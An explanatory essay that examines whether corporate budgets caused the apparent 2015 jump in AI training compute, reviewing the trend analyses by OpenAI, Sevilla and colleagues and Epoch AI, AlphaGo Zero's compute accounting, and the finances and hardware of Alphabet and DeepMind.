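# Corporate budgets and the 2015 break in AI training compute

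## What is the break in the compute trend?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers who study progress in machine learning follow it closely because the other two main ingredients, data and algorithms, are much harder to measure. It grew slowly for half a century, roughly as fast as computer chips improved, and began to grow far faster around 2010. Then, in late 2015, a handful of models appeared that used much more compute than even the faster trend would predict. The first was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, and large firms trained nearly all of those that followed. The researchers who described this break in 2022 suggested that large companies' bigger budgets caused it, but they did not test this explanation.

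### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, with 1e23 meaning 10 to the power 23, and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public list of notable models, estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, took 4.7e17 FLOP to train in 2012. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5e26 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more.

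Developers often leave these totals out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two usual methods. The first counts operations from the model's design. Running a training example through a neural network takes about two FLOP per connection, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each connection should change takes about four more. The estimator multiplies the resulting six FLOP per connection by the number of connections, the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. The second method uses hardware details, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the chips actually reached.

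The two methods can agree well. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the study that first drew wide attention to the trend, applied both to AlexNet. Counting operations from the model's design gave about 4.7e17 FLOP. The other method gave about 5e17 FLOP, based on the developers' report of training on two graphics chips for five to six days and an assumed 33% of peak speed. Across its whole dataset, OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but errors of that size do little harm when training compute grows by many orders of magnitude.

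By convention, training compute covers only the final training run. Developers also do trial runs and train the same model several times to find good settings, but they rarely report how much compute this took. Training compute therefore understates the total a project used, which matters when using it to estimate the project's cost.

### Why the trends are straight lines

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a model published at the start of the period uses C₀ operations and the doubling time is T, then the trend after a time t is

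C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T).

On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots off the top. Taking logarithms turns it into

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + 0.301 × t/T,

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. That is the equation of a straight line. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies by ten, steady exponential growth is therefore straight, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. A doubling time of six months, for example, means a factor of four each year, or a rise of 0.6 orders of magnitude.

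The trend line for training compute changed slope around 2010, while the claim about 2015 is mainly that the line's height changed.

### One line in 2018, two in 2022

For the OpenAI study, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez collected 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and fitted a single trend line to them, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, in 2017. If compute had doubled every two years, the rate usually given in Moore's law for the density of transistors on a chip, it would have risen sevenfold. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had roughly followed Moore's law until 2012.

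The 300,000-fold figure depends heavily on its last point, AlphaGo Zero. The model learned by playing against itself, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* points out that most of its compute went into simulating games to learn from. Whether those games belong in the total is a matter of definition. OpenAI's figures imply roughly 1.5e23 FLOP for the model, while Epoch AI's later list has 6.5e20, more than two hundred times less. Leaving out the simulated games could produce such a difference, though Epoch AI gives no reason for its number.

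The trend soon stopped holding, even by OpenAI's own way of counting. Alex Lyzhov observed in 2021 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the roughly 31 months between the two models.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) revisited the question in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using a much larger dataset of 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a model had to learn from data, have experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Models from 2020 onwards were too recent for citation counts to be informative, so the researchers used their own judgement. They excluded a few models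 with unusually low compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute for the rest.

They ended up with three lines:

| Trend | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | about 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | about 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | about 2.3-fold |

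The three eras in the paper's title follow from these lines. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, compute kept pace with Moore's law. The Deep Learning Era, named after the many-layered neural networks that came to dominate the field, began sometime between 2010 and 2012. The Large-Scale Era began with AlphaGo in late 2015.

The second era replaced the first, but the third runs alongside the second, so the chart shows two trend lines from late 2015. The lower line, for regular-scale models, continues at about the same rate, with a doubling time of 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months after, a difference well within the margin of error. The upper line starts far above it and climbs more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues warn that the slower climb may be noise because the upper line is based on so few models.

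A model belongs to the second, large-scale line if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. The researchers chose that threshold to match a selection they had already made by eye, which leaves some doubt about whether the second line is real.

The paper is inconsistent about how far apart the two trend lines are. The abstract says the large-scale models had "10 to 100-fold" larger requirements, while the conclusion says the new trend starts two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000-fold) above the old one. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the gap at different dates. In the fits for 2016 to 2022, the lower line runs from 3e18 to 2e22 FLOP and the upper one from 4e21 to 6e23. The gap shrinks from about 1,300-fold to 30-fold because the lower line rises faster. Sevilla and colleagues do not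 offer this explanation, and it is hard to square with the abstract, which describes the models when the trend emerged, when the fitted gap is widest. The original AlphaGo, which Epoch AI now puts at 3.8e20 FLOP, was a little over 100-fold above the start of the lower line.

The size of the jump affects how plausibly money can explain it. At constant prices, a tenfold jump in compute needs a budget ten times larger for the run, which a company might find by moving money within its research spending. A thousandfold jump would be much harder to fund that way.

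Fitting two lines could also explain OpenAI's steep slope. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to their own data for the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, very close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the two studies differ little on the models themselves. When they removed the seven large-scale models from that period, the doubling time of the rest lengthened to 4.5 months, and for regular-scale models after 2017 it was 4.2. On this reading, OpenAI had fitted one line to two groups of models, and part of the jump between the groups made that line steeper.

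But the researchers acknowledge that the same data can also be read more simply, as a single trend in which compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and somewhat more slowly afterwards. On that reading, there was no second trend to attribute to corporate budgets.

### The budget hypothesis

Sevilla and colleagues explain the break in only one clause of their main text. They write that large corporations trained the large-scale models, and that these firms' "larger training budgets presumably enabled them to break the previous trend". A training budget here means the money, and the time on machines it already owns, that an organisation allots to training a model.

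In an appendix, the researchers state the funding explanation more confidently, without the word "presumably". They prefer two lines to one because the two-line account fits the years after 2017 better and because they think "a drastic departure in funding" explains the models on the upper line. In the main text they use budgets to explain the break, but here the change in funding is part of the evidence that there was a break at all. If the case for a separate upper line depends partly on believing that its funding was different, then the existence of that line is weak evidence for a difference in funding. Only figures from outside the compute data, on what the runs cost and what the firms had to spend, can settle the question.

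A second appendix shifts the claim again, this time to companies' willingness to spend. It says that from 2016 onwards companies "were willing to spend significantly more compute", and therefore more money, than earlier trends would have predicted. A firm may have had the money for years and only then seen a reason to spend it this way. The researchers concede that without inside knowledge they cannot easily tell whether the big projects continued an old trend or formed a separate category. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the same team's summary for a wider audience, is more careful about cause. It says the split in the trend "coincides with" a shift towards major projects at large corporations, and gives DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

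The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on the run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. The money spent equals the organisation's available funds multiplied by the share it is willing to commit to one model. Compute can therefore jump because the organisation has more money, commits a larger share of it to one model, or gets more operations per dollar. "Larger training budgets" could mean either of the first two.

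So the hypothesis contains two questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is why large firms could outspend universities and public laboratories. The answer involves revenue, data centres and the rules by which public bodies allocate money, and it would explain who could train the largest models. It could be clear even if the upper line turned out to be an artefact of how the models were sorted.

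It is harder to establish whether this advantage caused the break, because firms had long held it, and a long-held advantage cannot by itself explain a jump at one particular date. Not every rich firm made the jump, either. In December 2015, two months after AlphaGo, Microsoft published ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that became one of the best-known models of the decade. Epoch AI puts it at 1e19 FLOP, nearly forty times less than AlphaGo. Microsoft could surely have paid for more. If budgets caused the break, then the amount some firms had, or were willing to spend on a single model, must have changed around 2015 by enough to match the gap. The number of chips that a single run could use also had to grow, since firms can buy a bigger run only if the extra chips can share the work. OpenAI attributed most of the growth it measured to advances that let a run use more chips, together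 with a willingness to pay for them.

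## Is the break real, or a product of how models were sorted?

The claim of a break depends on a group of models that stands apart from the rest. Sevilla and colleagues chose which models belonged to that group, and splitting almost any scatter of points into an upper and a lower part will produce two trend lines. Evidence of a break therefore has to be a feature of the data that the split could not have produced.

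### Sorting by eye, then by rule

The researchers marked the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would pick out the same ones. The rule takes all the models published within two years of the one in question, finds the mean m and the standard deviation s of the logarithms of their compute, and calculates

z = (log C − m) / s,

where C is the model's own compute. A z of 0 means a typical amount of compute for the time, and a z of 1 means one standard deviation more than that. The researchers applied their cut-off of 0.76 only to the later years, from about 2016. The number of large-scale models varies between 16 and 20 from one table of the paper to another.

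Because the rule measures every model against its neighbours, some models will always lie above the cut-off. If there were only one kind of model, and the logarithms of compute at any date followed a normal distribution, about 22% of models would have a z above 0.76. That would be about 18 of the 79 models in the fits for 2016 to 2022, and chance would often move that number by three or four. The actual number of large-scale models was 19, so the count cannot show that a second group exists.

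The distance between the two lines is no better as evidence. In the same illustration, the models above the cut-off average 1.34 standard deviations above the mean and the others average 0.39 below it, so the cut alone separates them by 1.7 standard deviations. The size of that gap in orders of magnitude depends on how widely the models scatter. The paper's single line for 2016 to 2022 rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude and accounts for a third of the variation, which implies a standard deviation around the line of very roughly 1.5 orders. The cut alone would then separate the two groups by about 2.6 orders, or nearly 400-fold. The gap between the paper's two lines narrows over time and averages about 200-fold on a logarithmic scale. Cutting one bell curve in two could easily produce a gap of that size, but it would not explain why the gap narrows.

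A gap in the data, or two separate peaks, would be better evidence of two groups. The researchers did not look for either, but they did test whether lower cut-offs changed their results, and their counts allow a rough check. The fourth column below gives the share of models that a single bell curve would put above each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Large-scale models | Share of all 83 | Share from one bell curve | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
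|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 24% | 22% | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 31% | 27% | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 39% | 29% | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the choice of cut-off makes little difference, which is true of the doubling times. But lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 models, when a bell curve would have about six in that range. The models are crowded just below the cut-off, where there should be a gap. The extra models could be part of a second peak, but then 0.76 would fall inside that peak rather than at its edge.

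The researchers themselves found the boundary hard to draw. They name 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. That is a large number of doubtful cases when the upper group has about 20 models. A second group could still exist, since two heavily overlapping groups would also leave no gap, but the distribution of models gives little reason to believe in one.

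### Evidence that does not need the cut-off

One of the other reasons Sevilla and colleagues believed in the break was that the regular-scale models seemed to carry on as before. The trend line for all models before 2016 ends at about 3e18 FLOP, and the line for later regular-scale models starts at the same level. They took this as support for treating the large-scale models as separate. However, they had removed high-compute models only from the later years. If every model stays in, the later line starts at 1e19 FLOP, about three times the level where the earlier line ends, which is a small step for data that scatter over several orders of magnitude.

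Record-setting models are stronger evidence that the break is real. Each used more compute than every model before it, so identifying them requires no cut-off or judgement by eye. The line through the seven records from 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3e18 FLOP, while the line through the later records starts at 4e21 FLOP, more than 1,000 times higher. The researchers saw a discontinuity around September 2015.

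They also warned against reading much into it. A few unusually expensive projects can dominate a list of records, and each of these lines has fewer than ten points. The researchers had decided in advance where to split the data. Even if the records had climbed steeply over two or three years on either side of the split, rather than jumping suddenly, two separately fitted lines would still not meet.

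### The weight of two Go programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in October 2017, set two of the records. Epoch AI described them as the first models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. By Epoch's older estimate, AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than GPT-3 and held the record for almost four years.

Points that far from the rest can tilt a trend line, in a direction that depends on where they fall. AlphaGo Zero was at the right-hand end of the chart in OpenAI's 2018 study and made the line steeper, while the two programs came early in the 2022 study's large-scale line and made it shallower. A reader raised this objection soon after the 2022 study appeared, and one of its authors replied that they were sympathetic to treating both programs as off-trend. The paper's own numbers also support the objection. Compute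 in the large-scale group doubled every 3.0 months until the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months after that, so a single straight line fits the group badly.

When Sevilla and colleagues left the two programs out of the records, a line fitted the remaining models much better, explaining 93% of the variation instead of 66%. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, close to the 7.2 months of the years before 2016. The discontinuity shrank, but the later line now started at 1e21 FLOP, still more than 300 times the level at which the earlier line ended. The two programs therefore account for much of the apparent slowdown in the large-scale line, but not for the jump in the records.

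They also underlie the main statistical argument for preferring two lines to one, which is a stall that Alex Lyzhov (2021) reported in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, and less than once between 2018 and 2021.

But the stall appears only when growth is measured from AlphaGo Zero. Apart from the Go programs, the largest model of early 2018 on Epoch AI's current list is ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image-recognition network trained with 8.7e21 FLOP. GPT-3, two years later, used 3.1e23 FLOP, 36 times as much, which implies a doubling time of about five months.

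Lyzhov's finding also depended on a disputed estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. A commenter pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4e24 FLOP, which assumed that 600 versions had each trained for 14 days. That figure would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov, who thought DeepMind had trained the versions in turn, put the total at about 2e23. Another commenter then noticed that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold several of them, and reduced the figure to 6e22. The highest and lowest estimates differ 40-fold, even though DeepMind had described the system in a journal article. Epoch AI now puts the total at 1.1e23.

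### A bend in 2018

Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for models since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 study. It dropped the 0.76 rule and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when they were released. This definition is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and very small models.

By this definition, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Using the top five or top twenty models instead hardly changed the result. The old 0.76 rule would have given 3.7-fold a year on the same data, so replacing it changed the estimate by far more than the stated margin of error.

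Epoch AI then compared four shapes for the trend on a logarithmic chart: a straight line, a line with one bend, a line with one jump and a new slope after it, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth keeps accelerating. A more flexible shape will always fit at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion,

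BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities that the fit can adjust, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence.

| Shape | BIC, all frontier models | BIC without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Date of change without them (90% interval) | Yearly growth after the change |
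|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239.3 | 222.4 | none | 5.3-fold throughout |
| One bend | 201.4 | 201.5 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2-fold |
| One jump and a new slope | 195.1 | 203.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8-fold |
| Hyperbolic curve | 276.1 | 261.6 | none | not applicable |

Epoch AI prefers to leave out the two Go programs and describe the trend as a bend, with growth slowing to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. A straight line fits much worse, so the trend did change, but a bend and a jump score almost equally well. With the Go programs included, the jump scores best, and its most likely date is June 2018.

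In 2023, Andrew Lohn had already found a similar slowdown in Epoch AI's data. According to Epoch AI, he looked at models whose compute came within 10% of the previous record and found a slower trend after about 2017. A line with a bend fit better than a straight line by 32 points. Choosing models by their distance from the record makes the result more sensitive to outliers than the top-ten definition does, but both methods give much the same date.

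These results weaken the case for a break in 2015. The search could have placed the change in any year with at least ten models on each side, and it found a slowdown in 2018. Before 2018, frontier models follow one steep trend through 2015, which is close to the single-trend reading that Sevilla and colleagues considered and set aside in 2022. Epoch AI has tentatively suggested that, until 2018, researchers had been using much less compute than was available to them.

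Google is the company most closely tied to the break. When Epoch AI ran the comparison on only the largest Google and DeepMind models, the best date for a change was again January 2018, with intervals beginning in mid-2017. Epoch AI still kept the straight line for these models because the more flexible shapes were slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit. For notable models of every size, a straight line showing growth of 4.1-fold a year did about as well as any alternative.

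Still, the 2024 analysis does not rule out a break in 2015. With the Go programs left out, the interval for the date of a jump runs from September 2014 to June 2020, which includes late 2015. Each shape that Epoch AI tested also allows only one change. If compute jumped in 2015 and its growth slowed in 2018, the best fit would include only the change that improved the score more. A list of the ten largest models also can't show whether there was a separate group of smaller ones.

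### Why AlphaGo Zero's total fell 500-fold

The revised estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is 6.5e20 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, an older version of Epoch AI's table, gives 3.41e23, more than 500 times as much. The estimate for AlphaGo Master was once above 1e23, but it was 3.4e20 in Epoch AI's table of training costs in December 2026. If the new numbers are right, neither program set a record for training compute.

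A typing error seems unlikely, since both entries fell by a similar amount. More likely, Epoch AI stopped counting the simulated games. The older entry clearly included them, since the machines' playing time in its notes is 29 million games multiplied by 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move.

The older table also has enough detail to estimate the compute for learning alone. AlphaGo Zero's network had 46.4 million adjustable weights. It slid the same small filters over the whole board, so it used nearly all of those weights at each of the 361 points, for a total of about 1.7e10 connections. At six FLOP per connection, learning from one board position took about 1e11 FLOP. If the network learned once from each of the 5.8 billion positions listed in the table, the total comes to 5.8e20 FLOP, within about 10% of the new entry. Playing took far more compute, because the program examined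 many possible continuations before choosing a move. The old total works out to nearly 6e13 FLOP per move, more than 500 times the compute for learning from one position.

The cost table puts AlphaGo Zero's cost at 30 times that of JFT, a Google image-recognition model, even though JFT is listed with slightly more compute. That would make sense if AlphaGo Zero's cost estimate still included the machines that played its training games but its compute estimate did not.

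All this remains an inference. Epoch AI's rules for estimating compute do not mention self-play, and the *Changelog* for its database's documentation lists no change to how it counts self-play games. If such a rule exists, it may not cover every game-playing system, since AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, still have totals of 1.1e23 and 6.7e22.

The higher figure for AlphaGo Zero, which includes self-play, is more useful for assessing the budget hypothesis, since DeepMind needed machines for the games as well as for the learning. But a database that counts self-play for AlphaGo Zero should also count it for other programs that learned this way, so that inconsistent counting does not affect the trend.

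### The jump in the current data

On the revised list, the original AlphaGo still set a record, but by only about a quarter. Epoch AI now lists it at 3.8e20 FLOP, against 3.0e20 for SNM-skip, a language model Google had published ten months earlier. The steep rise came before AlphaGo. The record went from 3.4e18 FLOP in June 2014 to 5.6e19 in September and reached SNM-skip's 3.0e20 in December, a nearly 90-fold increase in less than six months. After AlphaGo, the record rose to 6.6e21 in September 2016 with GNMT, Google's translation system, then less than doubled over the next three years.

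The line drawn through the records in 2022 reached only 3e18 by 2016, so the dataset behind it probably either lacked SNM-skip or had a much lower figure for it. That may explain much of the apparent jump in late 2015. But one entry is weak evidence for moving the date, and these estimates can be far off. Epoch AI gives its best-supported figures a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, and its speculative ones a factor of 31. Even without SNM-skip, though, AlphaGo would be only seven times the previous record, which another Google language model set in September 2014.

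The current list also allows a more direct search for a gap. It has 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2017, with compute from 2.3e15 to 6.6e21 FLOP. Dividing that range into bands of one order of magnitude, starting at 1e15, gives 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 and 3 models. No band is empty, and there is only a slight bulge near the top. The trend rose by about 1.4 orders of magnitude over those 27 months, which could blur a narrow gap, but a clean separation of two or three orders should still be visible. If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were put back above 1e23, they would sit alone above an empty band from 1e22 to 1e23.

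All of these lists leave out many models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours published papers over unpublished commercial systems. If firms were already training large models before 2015 without publishing the details, part of the break could be a change in what they chose to publish. They also say that notable models tend to be large and recent. Adding more obscure papers evenly across the years would lower the trend lines without changing their slopes, but recent obscure papers are easier to find, so in practice the additions would be uneven.

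The criteria for notability have since come to include training cost. Under Epoch AI's current rules, a model can qualify on cost alone if it cost more than $1 million to train or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Cheaper models have to qualify through citations, performance or use. The list is therefore a poor guide to how the typical model compares with the largest, especially in recent years, when many more training runs pass the cost threshold.

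These problems are less likely to affect the top of the list, because a published model that used far more compute than its rivals rarely goes unnoticed. Twelve of the 41 models from late 2015 to 2017 have at least 1e20 FLOP. Google or DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, built ten of them, two with university partners. The other two are an OpenAI program for Dota 2 and Carnegie Mellon's Libratus. None of the listed models from Microsoft, Facebook and Salesforce in those years reaches 1e20 FLOP.

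## Where did large firms get the money and machines?

Google and DeepMind built most of the largest models of late 2015 to 2017, so the finances of their parent company, Alphabet, matter most. Alphabet spent $12.3 billion on research and development in 2015, $13.9 billion in 2016 and $16.6 billion in 2017, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2017). These sums cover work on all of its products, including AI.

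Even the most expensive training runs cost little compared with these budgets. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that the computing for AlphaGo Zero, including trial runs, cost very roughly $10 million. That is 0.06% of what Alphabet spent on research and development in 2017, or about five hours of that spending. Even if Alphabet had increased its spending per project a thousandfold, from $10,000 to $10 million, each project would still have taken less than a thousandth of the total.

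Much of that total was already committed, though. It consists mainly of pay and offices for research staff, along with equipment and its depreciation (the value it loses each year). Managers can't quickly move money from salaries to chips, so the growth in equipment costs is a fairer comparison. Within research and development, equipment and depreciation costs rose by about $388 million in 2016 and $569 million in 2017. A $10 million project would have taken less than 3% of either increase.

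Alphabet also had plenty of money outside its research budget. Its capital expenditure, which includes data centres, was $13.2 billion in 2017. It held $58.7 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2013, nearly two years before AlphaGo, and $101.9 billion at the end of 2017. These well-documented figures leave little doubt that Alphabet could afford the large models, but it could also have afforded them earlier.

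### Machines bought for other work

A large firm may not have to buy anything for a training run, because it already owns many machines that serve its users. Much of their work is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. OpenAI said in 2018, without giving figures, that inference still took most of the compute spent on neural networks. Companies could therefore switch chips from inference to training, or afford to buy far more of them.

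Facebook engineers Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues explain in *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* that the company needs enough servers for its busiest hours, so many stand idle when fewer people are online. Facebook already trained some models, including those that rank News Feed posts, on ordinary server processors, and the engineers saw the off-peak hours as an enormous pool of extra capacity. In slides for a May 2018 talk, Hazelwood (2018) described the idle machines on nights and weekends as "free".

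By a rough calculation, 10,000 server processors that were idle for eight hours a night could supply about 6e19 floating-point operations (FLOP) each night. Six nights would match the original AlphaGo's 3.8e20 FLOP. The calculation uses a peak speed of 1.3 trillion FLOP per second, which *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives for a server processor that Google used in 2015. It also uses OpenAI's assumption that training on ordinary processors reaches about 17% of peak speed.

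But 10,000 processors would have to share the work efficiently. In ordinary training, the machines regularly pause to combine their updates, so the fastest must wait for the slowest. In one of Facebook's server designs, four machines shared a single network connection, which would become a bottleneck if they all sent their updates at once. The software also had to save its progress and stop whenever users came back. In 2018, more than two years after AlphaGo, Hazelwood and colleagues described all this as a major ongoing effort.

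Facebook's idle machines were also mostly the wrong kind for training. The company served its users mainly from ordinary processors and kept its graphics chips, or GPUs, mainly for training. It had bought those GPUs for that purpose, so they were not spare capacity.

Google's large training runs of 2016 used GPUs as well. OpenAI's notes list 60 GPUs for Xception, an image-recognition network, 96 for the translation system GNMT, and 800 for Neural Architecture Search, which trained thousands of small networks to find a good design. Jouppi and colleagues confirm that Google bought GPUs for training. So there is good evidence that large firms had idle machines, but little evidence that they used them to train the models at the break.

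### What a run costs the owner of the chips

Even when a firm has to set its own chips aside for training, it pays much less than the public rental price. A cloud provider's price has to cover hardware, electricity, buildings, staff and the hours when nobody rents the machines, plus a profit. A firm that owns its chips avoids that profit margin and can use them for other work before and after the training run.

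Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated both prices for models from October 2015 to 2023. For the owner's price they used the amortised cost, which is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as better chips come out, at the rate at which GPUs were improving. The hardware part of the cost is then approximately

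cost = V × (h / 8,760) × 0.32,

where V is the value of the hardware at the start of the run, h is the number of hours it runs for, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For $10,000 worth of hardware, this comes to about 37 cents an hour. Across the frontier models, cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average.

Training on idle chips is cheaper still. If hardware loses value because better chips appear, it does so whether or not anyone uses it, so the only extra cost of using it is electricity. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, chips, servers and networking make up about 90% of the amortised cost, and electricity makes up the rest. Training on idle chips would therefore cost about a tenth of the amortised cost, or a twentieth of the cloud price. The figure may be lower, because idle machines also draw power. Jouppi and colleagues measured a GPU server that drew 357 watts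 when idle and 991 when busy.

Carey guessed, without giving a source, that cloud compute cost ten times as much as Google's internal compute. His figure lies between the twofold gap for chips in regular use and the twentyfold gap for idle ones. Either gap could be right for a particular run, depending on what the chips would otherwise have been doing. If training displaced paying work, the cost was the lost income from that work. If Google had to buy more chips, it needed the full purchase price up front.

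An existing fleet helps most with that purchase price. Cottier and colleagues found that buying all the hardware for a run costs one to two orders of magnitude more than the amortised cost. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, they estimated $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the amortised cost. A newcomer has to buy the hardware or pay cloud prices, but a firm with many projects can spread the purchase price across them. According to a press report quoted by Carey, DeepMind did this with the machines that trained AlphaGo Zero.

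These are outsiders' estimates, since Google has not published what its machines cost. The twofold gap is the best supported, because it uses actual hardware and rental prices where available. The twentyfold gap is an inference that holds only for machines that would otherwise sit idle.

### Why Google built its own chip

The same calculation led Google to develop its custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google had discussed putting special chips in its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare capacity.

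In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognised their speech would require its data centres to double in size. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. Google therefore began an urgent project to build a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. It designed, built and deployed the chip in its data centres within 15 months, and has used it since 2015.

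A project like this pays off only for a company that needs many chips. If the design costs F dollars, each chip costs v dollars to make and the company makes N of them, then the average cost per chip is

F/N + v.

Suppose, for illustration, that designing a chip costs $50 million and making each one costs $500. A laboratory that needed 1,000 chips would pay $50,500 per chip, and a company that needed 100,000 would pay $1,000. A company that makes its own chips also avoids paying the chip seller's profit. But a company that needs only a few chips does better to buy them.

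Google did not disclose what the TPU cost to design or make, so this part of the explanation rests on indirect evidence. Jouppi and colleagues also withheld the prices Google paid for other chips, and used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. By that measure, a server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as well at inference as one with GPUs. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the production cost of TPUs, and warn that their cost figures for models trained on TPUs are less certain than the rest.

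The first TPU was of little use for ordinary training. It was designed to calculate with small whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for inference, but nearly all training at the time used floating-point numbers. The chip may still have helped training indirectly by taking over inference work that would otherwise have needed other machines.

DeepMind's Go programs are an important exception. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute to play its practice games than to learn from them. Choosing a move is inference, because the program runs its network without changing it, so a chip designed for voice search could do this work too. Google ran AlphaGo on TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues included it among the six programs they used to measure the chip, which together represented 95% of the chip's workload. Carey also assumed that AlphaGo Zero used TPUs when he estimated its cost.

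Cheap inference could therefore help to explain the two most extreme points in the 2022 study, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It is a less convincing explanation of the original AlphaGo. In a passage Carey quotes, DeepMind reported using 50 GPUs for one day for one stage of that program's training, and many organisations could have bought or rented that many.

### A parent company that covers the losses

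Money and machines are of little use unless someone can commit enough of them to one project. At Facebook, an internal scheduler assigned most of the company's training jobs to a shared pool of GPUs and ordinary processors. With such a system, a team can get more chips without buying any, as long as managers give its project priority. Large firms also employ permanent engineers to design and maintain their machines. The paper on the TPU, for example, has more than 70 authors.

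We can only infer how DeepMind's managers divided up machine time, but its finances are better documented because British law requires it to publish accounts. Journalists reported the main figures each year. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* covers 2015 and 2016, Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* covers 2017, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* covers 2018. For 2019, City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* gives total expenses, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives staff costs.

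| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Staff and related costs | All other expenses | Total expenses | Loss for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 44 | about 10 | about 54 | – |
| 2016 | 40 | 105 | 59 | 164 | 124 |
| 2017 | 54 | 200 | 134 | 334 | 302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | about 175 | about 573 | 470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 468 | 249 | 717 | 477 |

The totals for 2015 and 2018 are less certain than the others. Business Insider reported £54 million as the loss for 2015, but this is probably total expenses, because it also reported 2016's total expenses of £164 million as a loss. The 2018 total is revenue plus the loss, so it may include some interest and tax.

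From 2016 to 2019, staff accounted for 60% to 70% of DeepMind's expenses. The remainder grew quickly, but it also includes property, professional fees and donations, so it gives only an upper limit on computing costs. The closest figure to a separate computing bill is a £41.1 million "management service fee" in 2016, which according to Quartz included property as well as running and maintaining computer systems. DeepMind attributed part of the increase in its expenses in 2017 and 2019 to technical infrastructure, but the reported figures don't show how much.

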